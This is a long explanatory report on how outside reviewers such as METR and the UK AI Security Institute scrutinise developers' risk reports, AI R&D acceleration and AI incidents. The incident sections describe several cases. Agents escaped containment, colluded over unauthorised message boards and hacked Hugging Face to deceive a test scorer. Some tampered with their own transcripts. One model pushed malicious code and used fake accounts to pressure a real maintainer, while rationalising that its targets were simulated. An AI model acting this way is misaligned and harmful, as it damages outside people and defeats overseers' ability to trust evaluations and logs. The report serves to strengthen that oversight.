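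METR's main worry was that evaluation awareness might have weakened the alignment assessment. It also thought several supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments, and it recommended a closer look at whether the model disguised misaligned reasoning. METR still agreed with Anthropic about the overall risk, partly because the public had been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. It wrote that it would have been less confident without that record.

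A few weeks without a visible incident are more reassuring if a dangerous model would probably have caused one by then. If a dangerous model had a 50% chance of causing one in that time, and a safe model had no chance, then seeing none would halve the odds that Opus 4.6 was dangerous. If the chance were 10%, the odds would fall by only a tenth. For a model that was trying to avoid notice, the chance would probably be closer to 10%.

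### Automated research: May 2026

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report included a section on models that automate research and development. If AI greatly speeds up the creation of better AI, extreme capabilities could appear before anyone has prepared for them. Anthropic claimed there was a very low risk that Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field.

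Much of the evidence for this claim was not public. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists internal tests of AI research skills, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. Anthropic gave METR additional non-public material, and METR drew on what it had learned in an earlier review.

METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. It objected to the small number of respondents, the coarse answer options and how Anthropic had framed the survey. It also knew from its own research how badly people answer such questions. In its 2025 trial, for instance, programmers believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

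METR also found a plain error in Anthropic's summary, which counted one respondent's missing answer as a "no." This made the staff look more united than they were. In a survey of 20 people, for example, one answer accounts for five percentage points. METR called the error a significant problem with how Anthropic had presented its evidence.

A more important problem was that Anthropic's argument addressed only models that could take over research entirely. METR replied that a model might speed up research substantially while people still did part of the work, which could contribute to the same danger. Even a flawless survey showing that no model could replace a researcher would not rule this out.

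METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence that had appeared since Opus 4.6's release. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on what Anthropic presented. METR's own tests indicated that the model could not carry out research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated any of them.

METR therefore accepted Anthropic's conclusion but rejected its argument. The acceptance may be enough for someone who only wants to know whether Opus 4.6 was dangerous. But the rejection matters more in deciding how far to trust Anthropic's judgement of its own models, because Anthropic had been confident on evidence that METR thought could not justify confidence.

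METR's additional evidence also came too late to justify the release. If Opus 4.6 had been able to automate research, the harm would have begun while METR was waiting for signs that it could. The evidence would not apply to a more capable model either, and Anthropic would need a sound argument for that model before anyone had used it. The absence of public reports is particularly weak evidence about AI research, because companies do much of that work in secret.

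METR also wrote an updated review to cover Anthropic's planned changes to the public report and, as in March, directed readers to its review of the original. In its next risk report, in August, Anthropic addressed the gap about partial automation more directly by discussing how much AI was speeding up its research. It also described a new threshold for the automation of AI research and changes to its redaction and review policies. METR's criticism may have prompted some of these changes, but Anthropic could have had other reasons.

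### Misalignment: October 2026

The 186-page August report covered February to July 2026. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", as ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) pointed out. Anthropic also rated the risk from automated research "low", but less confidently, partly because its models had become too capable for its best tests to measure.

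Anthropic's case on misalignment in its *Risk Report* (2026) has eight main claims. These include that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in general is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that its safeguards would probably limit the harm from problems it knows about. Anthropic lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes, which had been METR's chief concern in March.

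Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication and to redact any part, but did neither. METR made minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments but did not change its conclusions. In a heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi sums up the result as METR questioning the methodology while affirming that the risk was low. METR's agreement about the risk deserves less weight here than in March, when it had its own test results to compare with Anthropic's account.

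Anthropic also asked a Claude model to review the same section, and the review took 24 minutes, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Claude's review called the section candid and largely faithful but described one part as "more reassuring than the full record supports". It objected that Anthropic had fully redacted one of the incidents most informative about alignment. It also disclosed that senior people at the company had argued both for and against raising the risk rating. Anthropic published these criticisms and called them fair. A developer's own model is a poor substitute for an independent reviewer, but this review made public a disagreement that the single official rating did not show.

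### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR had much better access for its second review of automated research. Between August 12 and October 29, 2026, it studied how fast Anthropic's models were improving and how much of that was due to AI. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

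thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's list of what Anthropic provided: benchmark scores for unreleased models; figures on computing power, headcount and spending on AI agents; records of how much code its staff produced; historical data on how efficiently it trained its models; and internal documents on research that AI had done autonomously. METR also held about 15 interviews. The two sides had agreed on the topics in advance and left out some especially sensitive ones. Two Anthropic researchers, whom METR believed to be the company's most knowledgeable on measuring acceleration, met with METR frequently and helped collect and analyse the data.

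Anthropic still withheld a few pieces of information it considered too sensitive. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR did not ask to use the unreleased models and Anthropic did not offer them. So METR could examine the scores and question the people who knew how Anthropic had produced them, but it did not rerun the tests.

Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that, by October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. METR had thought a marked acceleration unlikely beforehand, because research tends to bring diminishing returns and progress depends on growth in computing power. Some disagreement remained within the team.

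#### The benchmark estimate

The clearest public evidence for the estimate is a trend in test scores. Anthropic maintains its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models on this version rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). That rate is equivalent to about two years of earlier progress in one year.

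The interval leaves out some of the uncertainty. Brinsa notes that it covers errors in the models' scores but not the choice of which models to include. When METR tried other assumptions about task difficulty, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well. So a careful analyst could find either hardly any acceleration or nearly a tripling in the same scores.

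METR's estimate also depends on which developers are included, and it fell to 1.4 when the analysis covered models from every developer. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. Benchmarks also favour tasks that a computer can grade, and faster progress on those might not help much with messier work, such as deciding which experiment to try next.

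#### How much of it was due to AI

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. It was confident that Anthropic had not begun to increase its training compute faster, but found other explanations harder to exclude. METR thought factors besides AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, and one Anthropic researcher told it that hiring was probably the biggest cause of the acceleration. Anthropic's staff did not agree on AI's share.

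Interviews helped METR understand how AI might be having this effect. One researcher said staff used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried many more. People still directed most of the work, although staff also described early signs that AI might soon contribute more on its own.

METR gave little weight to the most dramatic figure it collected. In informal polls on the messaging service Slack, staff used emoji reactions to estimate how much AI helped them. On average, they said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. That was double what they had reported for an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, a few months before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR called the polls very loose evidence, consistent with its criticism of Anthropic's survey in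 May. Even accurate answers would not measure the overall speed of research, since a researcher who writes code 12 times as fast may still wait just as long for a training run to finish.

METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further progress within 12 months, but it was unsure of this too, because new information had changed its view of possible bottlenecks several times during the study.

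### Why Anthropic's figures were lower

In August Anthropic reported publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. According to Brinsa, the private version of the report gave a central estimate of just under two times the earlier pace. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

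In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published with the study on November 5, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 had been low. But it thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. It also concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to NDTV.

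Anthropic's published estimates rose during the autumn. According to thezvi, the estimate was at least 1.5 in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 in a later card for a Haiku model, before METR arrived at 1.9.

| Estimate | Source | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 2 | Anthropic's public August report | Speed of research with AI, compared with the same research without it |
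| Just below 2, possibly more | Anthropic's private August report | The same speed-up, with more of the uncertainty |
| About 1.7 | Anthropic's Haiku system card | Growth in benchmark scores, without the newest internal models |
| 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) | METR's benchmark analysis | Growth in benchmark scores since October 2025, compared with the earlier rate |
| About 2 (1.3 to 3) | METR's overall judgement | Improvement on well-specified tasks, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |

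The increase from 1.7 to 1.9 came from adding newer models that Anthropic had not released. METR dated each one by when most Anthropic employees could use it. An outsider who knew only about public releases would have had outdated information about the company's progress.

The August statement also used a different baseline from METR's headline estimate. Anthropic compared its research with what it would have achieved without AI, as Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) makes clear. METR compared the current pace with the earlier pace, whatever had caused the change. Suppose the pace had doubled and AI was responsible for 80% of the increase. Without AI, the pace would have been 1.2 times the old one, so AI would have multiplied it by about 1.67 (2 ÷ 1.2).

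Someone could therefore accept METR's central figures and still agree with Anthropic that AI had not doubled the speed of its research. The calculation is rough, because AI was already giving some help before October 2025, and METR thought the interviews and surveys were consistent with AI having doubled the pace. But the comparison shows that part of the apparent contradiction comes from how acceleration is defined. The definition does not explain the difference between "less than two" and "just below two, possibly more", which arose because Anthropic gave the public a simpler account of its uncertainty than the one it had.

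### Can a dispute end if the evidence is secret?

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic let METR publish its highest-level conclusions freely but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them, including its analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

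METR acknowledged that, under this arrangement, the public could not assess the evidence, compare it with other sources and reach its own conclusions, so readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety framework, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. In a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he said Anthropic made them because details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive, and because publishing them risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the danger METR was worried about. He thought Anthropic had made the right choice but said it was still weighing the pros and cons.

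The argument about a roadmap is serious. If a particular way of using AI had doubled the pace of research at one company, a detailed account could help every competitor do the same. But Anthropic would also want to keep such an account secret for purely commercial reasons. Both motives favour the same redactions, so an outsider cannot tell which motive explains a given redaction. METR reported Anthropic's reason without endorsing it.

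METR and Anthropic now agree on much. McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up the company's research, though by how much was hard to say. The private evidence also seems to have changed minds at METR, whose team had not expected a substantial acceleration, according to thezvi. Reviewers' conclusions are more convincing when the evidence has changed their minds. METR and Anthropic still did not agree on the size of the effect, so publishing everything would probably not have settled whether the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3.

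The public is in a weaker position. thezvi points out that someone looking only at released models could argue that progress jumped once, with the first Mythos model, and then continued at its old rate. The internal models' scores count against that reading, but nobody outside the company can test those models, so anyone who doubts the scores has to decide whether to believe METR and Anthropic.

There are reasons to believe METR. It takes no payment from Anthropic, and it criticised the company's public statement while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. It is harder to judge what Anthropic stood to gain from the result, because evidence of rapid progress could worry regulators but attract investors. McCandlish's agreement with METR was therefore not necessarily an admission against the company's interests.

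More people could examine the evidence without Anthropic publishing it. thezvi supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company, and thinks legislators should see METR's full report. A second group with the same access could also check whether METR's reading of the evidence was reasonable. Neither step would let everyone check the result, but the public would no longer depend on a single evaluator.

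Those who agreed about the pace still disagreed about its consequences. A few days after METR's report, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model did not trigger the company's threshold for automated research. thezvi objected in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic could not say this with confidence, because the model was close in ability to the internal one behind METR's estimate. On the day of METR's report, McCandlish had said that Anthropic planned to explain in the coming weeks where it stood relative to its safety framework.

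### OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss

METR's review of OpenAI's work on gpt-oss in 2025 was narrower, and readers can follow most of what each side did. OpenAI would not be able to withdraw access or add safeguards once people had downloaded the model, so it retrained the model as an attacker might. It wanted to see whether the model could reach the "High" capability threshold in the company's safety framework for biological and chemical weapons or for hacking.

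OpenAI gave METR and the other outside reviewers an early draft of its paper, a description of the training data, and transcripts from a trial of the method on another model, o4-mini. It asked for recommendations that concerned catastrophic risk, would improve elicitation or add tests, and could be carried out within 14 business days. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the model. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent.

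| Type of recommendation | Made | Implemented, by METR's count | Urgent ones implemented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better elicitation | 7 | 5 | 4 of 4 |
| Additional tests | 6 | 2 | 1 of 1 |
| Safeguards | 1 | 0 | None made |
| Other information | 3 | 1 | 0 of 1 |

METR's figures add up to eight, but OpenAI said it had incorporated nine. The difference may be because METR counted a request for clear criteria for the High threshold as only partly addressed.

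Several of the changes concerned ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can find errors in laboratory instructions. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, had beaten the expert baseline on all of the four biology tests except ProtocolQA, so a model's result on ProtocolQA could influence whether OpenAI classified the model as High. OpenAI corrected a version of the test that had overestimated performance and reran all the models. It also added laboratory instructions with deliberate errors to the retraining data, so that the model would practise a task closer to the test. At METR's request, OpenAI published more about how often the model refused to answer, which helps readers distinguish refusal from inability.

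OpenAI adopted two of the six proposals for additional tests. It explained to METR, and in the document it published with the model, why it declined recommendations. The one proposal about safeguards fell outside the final scope of the review, although an earlier version of OpenAI's guidelines had included safeguards.

The main disagreement was about the threshold. METR wanted OpenAI to state what result would lead it to classify a model as High, such as which expert scores the model would have to exceed. OpenAI replied that it made these decisions through a "holistic process" that also considered threats and available safeguards. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biological and chemical risk. It did not disclose them or explain how it had chosen and registered them.

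OpenAI's reluctance to publish also affected the review. A non-disclosure agreement required METR to submit its text to OpenAI for approval. METR's text originally compared the published paper with the earlier draft to show how OpenAI had responded to METR's request for clear criteria. OpenAI considered drafts confidential and asked METR to remove the comparison. METR complied and said its conclusions had not changed.

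Publishing a threshold would reveal much less about how to build a model than publishing the evidence in the Anthropic study would. It would also prevent a developer from moving the threshold after seeing a result. METR recognised that developers may need to revise their thresholds when new tests appear, and suggested that they disclose the current ones to the public, or at least to outside reviewers, before each evaluation begins.

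## How are conflicting accounts of an AI incident resolved?

An incident is better evidence than a test that a system can do something harmful or unauthorised, because the system has already done it. But the cause is harder to establish, because an incident usually happens once, in conditions nobody chose, whereas a tester can repeat the test and change one thing at a time. The developer usually holds the logs and the model, so outsiders have to infer the cause from what it shares.

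If a model attacks a real company during a security exercise, one reader of the logs may blame the engineers who left the exercise connected to the internet, while another may blame the model for attacking a company that nobody told it to attack. Both can be right, but better isolation would not change the model's behaviour.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, several models got around the controls that kept them off the internet while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face's. OpenAI attributes the incident mainly to an internal research model running with reduced safeguards. On August 26 it published a 37-page account, and METR and Redwood Research published 91 pages of their own, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

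METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs the attack from the agents' messages and written reasoning. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to leave each other messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that turned out to be impossible and were looking for a way to make the automated scorer pass them anyway. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* describes the agents as hacking Hugging Face to solve a test question, but METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked so they could deceive it. Deceiving the scorer is more worrying than stealing answers, because a model that can deceive one scorer might make other test results unreliable too.

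The two reports do not independently confirm each other. OpenAI drew on METR's findings, both organizations relied on OpenAI's records, and METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* also covers why the safeguards failed, which METR did not examine. Outside support for that part comes from advisers OpenAI engaged, including the security firm CrowdStrike. Hugging Face's records are a better check where they overlap with OpenAI's. For example, Hugging Face reported that it cut off the agents on July 13, and METR's reading of the transcripts supports that date.

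#### Scope and time

OpenAI set the period under investigation, June 26 to July 13, and agreed with METR on seven questions. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and they broke further into OpenAI's systems after July 13. Because these events fell outside the period, METR could not establish how the message-board use began or how far into the systems the agents eventually got. It also had no remit to judge OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation or planned repairs.

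The investigators originally had two days on site. After they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice, bringing the total to six days. The extra visits considerably improved the evidence. At first METR had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, so the set may have overrepresented agents that took part. On the last visit OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, which let METR estimate that over 90% of the 533 agents already established on the message board had quickly joined the attack. To check the new set's coverage, METR traced 100 random messages back to the agents that wrote them and concluded that the set contained a little over 90% of the relevant activity.

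#### The missing model

METR could not question the research model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said its own researchers could not use it either. That is a sensible precaution with a dangerous model, but it meant investigators could not rerun the model from a point before the attack, with one fact changed, to see whether it still attacked. Such replays would have been very informative. Without them, METR could not establish whether a clear warning would have stopped the agents, or whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. The agents' written reasoning may be incomplete, but it indicates that they recognised the attack as outside their task and joined anyway.

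#### AI agents as readers

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. METR had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol read them, using about $400,000 of free computing from OpenAI. These agents overlooked data, invented differences between two sets of transcripts, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents in the transcripts. In one case, an attacking agent had given a malicious submission an innocent description, and the analysis did not make clear that the description was deceptive.

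GPT-5.6 Sol analyzed the attack but had also taken part in it, accounting for about 5% of the agents, and METR could not rule out that the model had lied in its analysis. METR's account of the broad sequence of events is fairly reliable because METR could check it against the messages, but its account of the agents' motives and how well they worked together depends more on summaries that no person fully verified.

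#### Altered and redacted records

The agents had also tampered with the evidence. In at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, agents disguised some of their actions because they expected the scorer to read their records. All the cases METR found were small, obvious trials, but more skilful ones would have been harder to find. By July 19 agents also had administrative control of the system that held the message board, and OpenAI did not copy the board until the next day. METR thought it unlikely that the agents had deleted or edited messages, but could not rule it out. In October METR argued that companies should treat the tools that record agents' behaviour as security-critical infrastructure.

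OpenAI could redact any non-public information from METR's report. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, and removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model. METR stated that, apart from the redactions it noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions. METR also disclosed that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future had affected its judgement calls in drafting and redaction, but it stood by its conclusions.

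### Mythos 5 and the UK test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) caused an incident while testing models from Anthropic and OpenAI. On July 28, 2026, its security team noticed unusual transfers of data out of its research systems, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Agents in a hacking test had acted against real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and disabled some safety filters. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that AISI had not told the agents to stay off the internet and that they took 19 actions against outsiders.

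In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

AISI was therefore investigating an event it had taken part in. It has no product to sell, but it had designed the test, and The Record reports that AISI believes the design partly enabled the incident. This gave AISI a reason to emphasise the model's conduct, while Anthropic had a reason to emphasise the permissive conditions. The two also had different evidence, since AISI held the test records and Anthropic held the model's internals and training history.

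In August AISI still did not know when the agent had understood that its actions were real, or how far it had believed it was in a fictional scenario. AISI and Anthropic both ran experiments to find out. On October 23 AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), and Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

#### What the replays found

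In AISI's technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the test as a simulation and gave Mythos 5 a standard summary of what it had done so far. They then either let it continue or asked whether continuing would be harmful. They also repeatedly edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person unconnected with the test, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*.

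The edits did not reduce the rate of attack. When the researchers asked, Mythos 5 often agreed that attacking would harm a real person, yet it frequently attacked in the same situation. It justified this by wrongly concluding that the people were simulated. It never gave bad reasons for thinking that simulated targets were real. A merely confused model would probably have made both mistakes, so the pattern suggests that its reasoning was biased towards continuing the task.

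Anthropic replayed the incident from a particular point in the original transcript. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. The attack was therefore not a fluke once the model had reached that point, but the replays do not measure how often it would get there. In AISI's original test, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions of some kind in nine of 43 runs, or about 21%.

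Both organisations found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive of the models they tested. Their agreement is more convincing because each also published something that weakened its own position. AISI admitted that its design had contributed, and Anthropic reported the 83%.

#### What "it thought it was a simulation" is worth

A model that attacks real people because it sincerely believes they are simulated has made a factual mistake, but if it adopts that belief because it lets the model continue, the problem is its conduct. Anthropic had already changed its mind about this once. In July it disclosed three other incidents in which its models had attacked real systems during tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the models' internet access to a misconfiguration in a third party's test environment. Anthropic at first described these incidents as closer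 to operational failures because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) withdrew that reading in September. In one experiment, researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the evidence it had seen during an incident, piece by piece and without context. The copies were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system than the model had been at the time. The model could read the evidence correctly but did not do so while pursuing the task. Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based solely on what the model said it believed.

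Mythos 5 did stop in Anthropic's replays of that incident when researchers gave it unambiguous proof that it was on the real internet. In AISI's replays, a statement that the target was a real person made no difference. The results may differ because the evidence differed in strength or because the two incidents were different. The replays don't establish how much proof would reliably stop the model.

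Another limitation of every replay is that the model is right to think it is in a simulation, so someone could argue that an attack there reveals little about how it would treat real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such attacks as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. The original incident supports this recommendation, because Mythos 5 used the same justification when the people were real.

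#### Where the two studies differ

Järviniemi and colleagues found similar but less prominent problems in models from several companies. The Indian Express names OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as one of them. Anthropic's comparison makes Mythos 5 look more exceptional, and in September the company had described it as an apparent outlier on related tests. Replacing Mythos 5 removes much of the danger if it is an outlier, but if it is only the worst example, the cause may be methods that several companies use to train agents. Both studies can be accurate, because they used different models and scenarios. A model that attacks in 13% of replays could also fairly be described as either much better than Mythos 5 or still dangerous.

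Anthropic and AISI also disagree about why newer models did better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) gives two competing explanations, improved training and awareness of being evaluated. Anthropic suggested in September that changes in its training had reduced biased reasoning, while AISI observed in October that newer Claude models more often said they were being tested.

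Researchers could compare replays in which a model mentions a test with those in which it does not. Suppose a newer model attacks in 10% of replays and mentions a test in 60% of them. If it attacks equally often in both groups, awareness of the test probably explains little of the improvement. If it attacks in 2% of the replays where it mentions a test and 22% of the rest, awareness may explain much of it. The comparison would not be conclusive, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

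Recognising a test could also make a model more likely to attack, because it may conclude that nobody will be hurt. In Anthropic's September experiments, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5, and the two newer models did so only after stating that their environment was simulated. A model that recognises a test may also hold back because it concludes that someone is judging it.

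### What the first search missed

Investigators can only explain incidents that somebody has found. Anthropic based its July disclosure on a search by AI agents of roughly 141,000 transcripts in which it thought a model might have reached the internet. The search missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. Anthropic discovered the omission in August, while assembling records for METR, and found a fourth incident in the missing set, which had happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

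The first search had therefore found three of the four incidents Anthropic knew about by September. Preparing to show the records to an outsider led Anthropic to the missed incident before METR began its investigation.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times the original number. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. This is much more reassuring than the first result, but four known cases are too few to test the search well. A method that catches only 70% of such incidents would still find all four about 24% of the time (0.7⁴).

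Using Claude as the reviewer adds another uncertainty. When Anthropic tested new monitors that read models' reasoning after the event, they missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's claim that it was in a simulation. Anthropic's live monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught such behaviour. The wider search did find the Mythos 5 incident, but it might have missed others in which a model made a similar claim.

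AISI also searched about 40,000 past transcripts in its own archive. Other companies may have larger backlogs than the public record suggests. Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026) cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which models had bypassed monitors or guardrails, mostly in internal safety tests. Most of the results were not public, and none of those was known to have caused tangible harm.

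In September, OpenAI adopted a procedure that lets any employee flag misaligned behaviour and request a public report, according to ITPro. Technical staff decide whether to publish. OpenAI warned that the six cases it released with the procedure did not indicate how often such behaviour occurs.

### Who should investigate?

On July 28, 2026, METR proposed that independent researchers investigate serious cases of misaligned behaviour. The investigators would establish which models took part, what instructions the models had, what they did and why, and whether they collaborated or concealed their actions. The investigators would also ask whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the model would behave worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour.

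Answering the last question requires unusually deep access. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants to search training data for similar behaviour. For the most thorough investigations, METR suggests removing parts of the data and retraining to see whether the behaviour disappears.

METR reached its agreement with OpenAI the next day. The agreement covered questions close to those about what had happened, but not those about the wider pattern, the potential for worse behaviour or the role of training. Anthropic's September agreement with METR was broader: it gave METR an initial eight weeks and access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and it allowed employees to share confidential information. Both companies still decided whether to give METR access.

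A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and asked for "NTSB-level access and editorial independence". The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates air accidents in the United States and has legal authority to take custody of wreckage and flight recorders. The manufacturer and airline usually join the investigation because they know the aircraft best, but they cannot send their lawyers or insurers, and the board writes the findings.

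| | US air accident | Attack on Hugging Face | UK test of Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who secured the evidence? | NTSB | OpenAI | AISI for the test; Anthropic for the model's training |
| Who set the questions? | NTSB | OpenAI and METR, by agreement | AISI and Anthropic, each for its own study |
| Who controlled publication? | NTSB | METR, subject to OpenAI's redactions | AISI and Anthropic, each for its own study |
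| Could the company refuse? | No | Yes | Yes, except for records AISI already held |

Aviation investigations also separate cause from blame. Under international rules, their sole objective is to prevent further accidents. US law keeps the NTSB's conclusions about probable cause out of lawsuits for damages, although courts can use the facts its investigators gather. A company can therefore help explain a crash with less risk that its help will be used against it in court. OpenAI had no such protection, and California's lawsuit against it cites the Hugging Face attack. A similar rule for AI might make developers more candid, but people harmed by an incident would still need access to the facts.

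AI incidents can be harder to notice than plane crashes. Anthropic overlooked its January incident for about seven months, so an investigating body would also need some way of learning that an incident had happened. If the developer has preserved the model, however, investigators can rerun it as often as they like with one thing changed, which they cannot do with a crashed aircraft. A rule on securing evidence would therefore need to cover the model and its test environment as well as the logs, and provide a safe place to run the model.

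The Cyber Safety Review Board investigated major cybersecurity threats in the United States until the Trump administration cut it in January 2025. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators who already work inside a company could start an investigation sooner, because they would have agreed on access in advance and would know the company's systems. METR and OpenAI did not reach their agreement until 16 days after Hugging Face had cut off the agents. The LessWrong commenter goes further, proposing that the law compel companies to accept an investigation once an incident passes a set level of severity. Such a law would also have to require companies to report incidents before anyone had established their cause, because the company would often be the first to know how severe an incident was.

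## Who decides inside a company which evidence is enough?

At Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, executives or an internal committee decide whether the evidence about a model is good enough to justify releasing it. Staff prepare the evidence and outsiders may comment on it, but none of the three companies needs an outsider's agreement for an ordinary release.

### From staff to executives

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 8, sets out the steps for a risk report. Staff specialists assess the risks and write a draft, and colleagues check it for gaps and weak methods. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead with any development or release that depends on it. They approve the report before sending it, with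 their decision and the internal criticism, to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic created to protect its public-benefit mission.

The two executives cannot approve a report alone in one case. Anthropic might conclude that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, but justify going ahead because its models add little to what competitors' models already do. If that comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and the trust have to approve the report themselves. But the executives would usually be the first to judge how large a role it played.

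The Responsible Scaling Officer also interprets the policy, proposes changes to it, and receives complaints that the company has broken it. These duties mean the officer will know the policy well, but may have to judge a complaint about their own interpretation of it. Anthropic therefore lets staff take complaints to others, including a board member when the complaint is about the officer.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of internal leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs, and the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation. When OpenAI last revised the framework, it explained that the group can support a release, ask for more tests or call for stronger protection. A board committee, which OpenAI (2025) says was formed in May 2024, oversees the leadership's decisions. If executives overrule the group, the committee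 has a specific disagreement to examine, whereas Anthropic's directors have to look for disagreements in the internal feedback.

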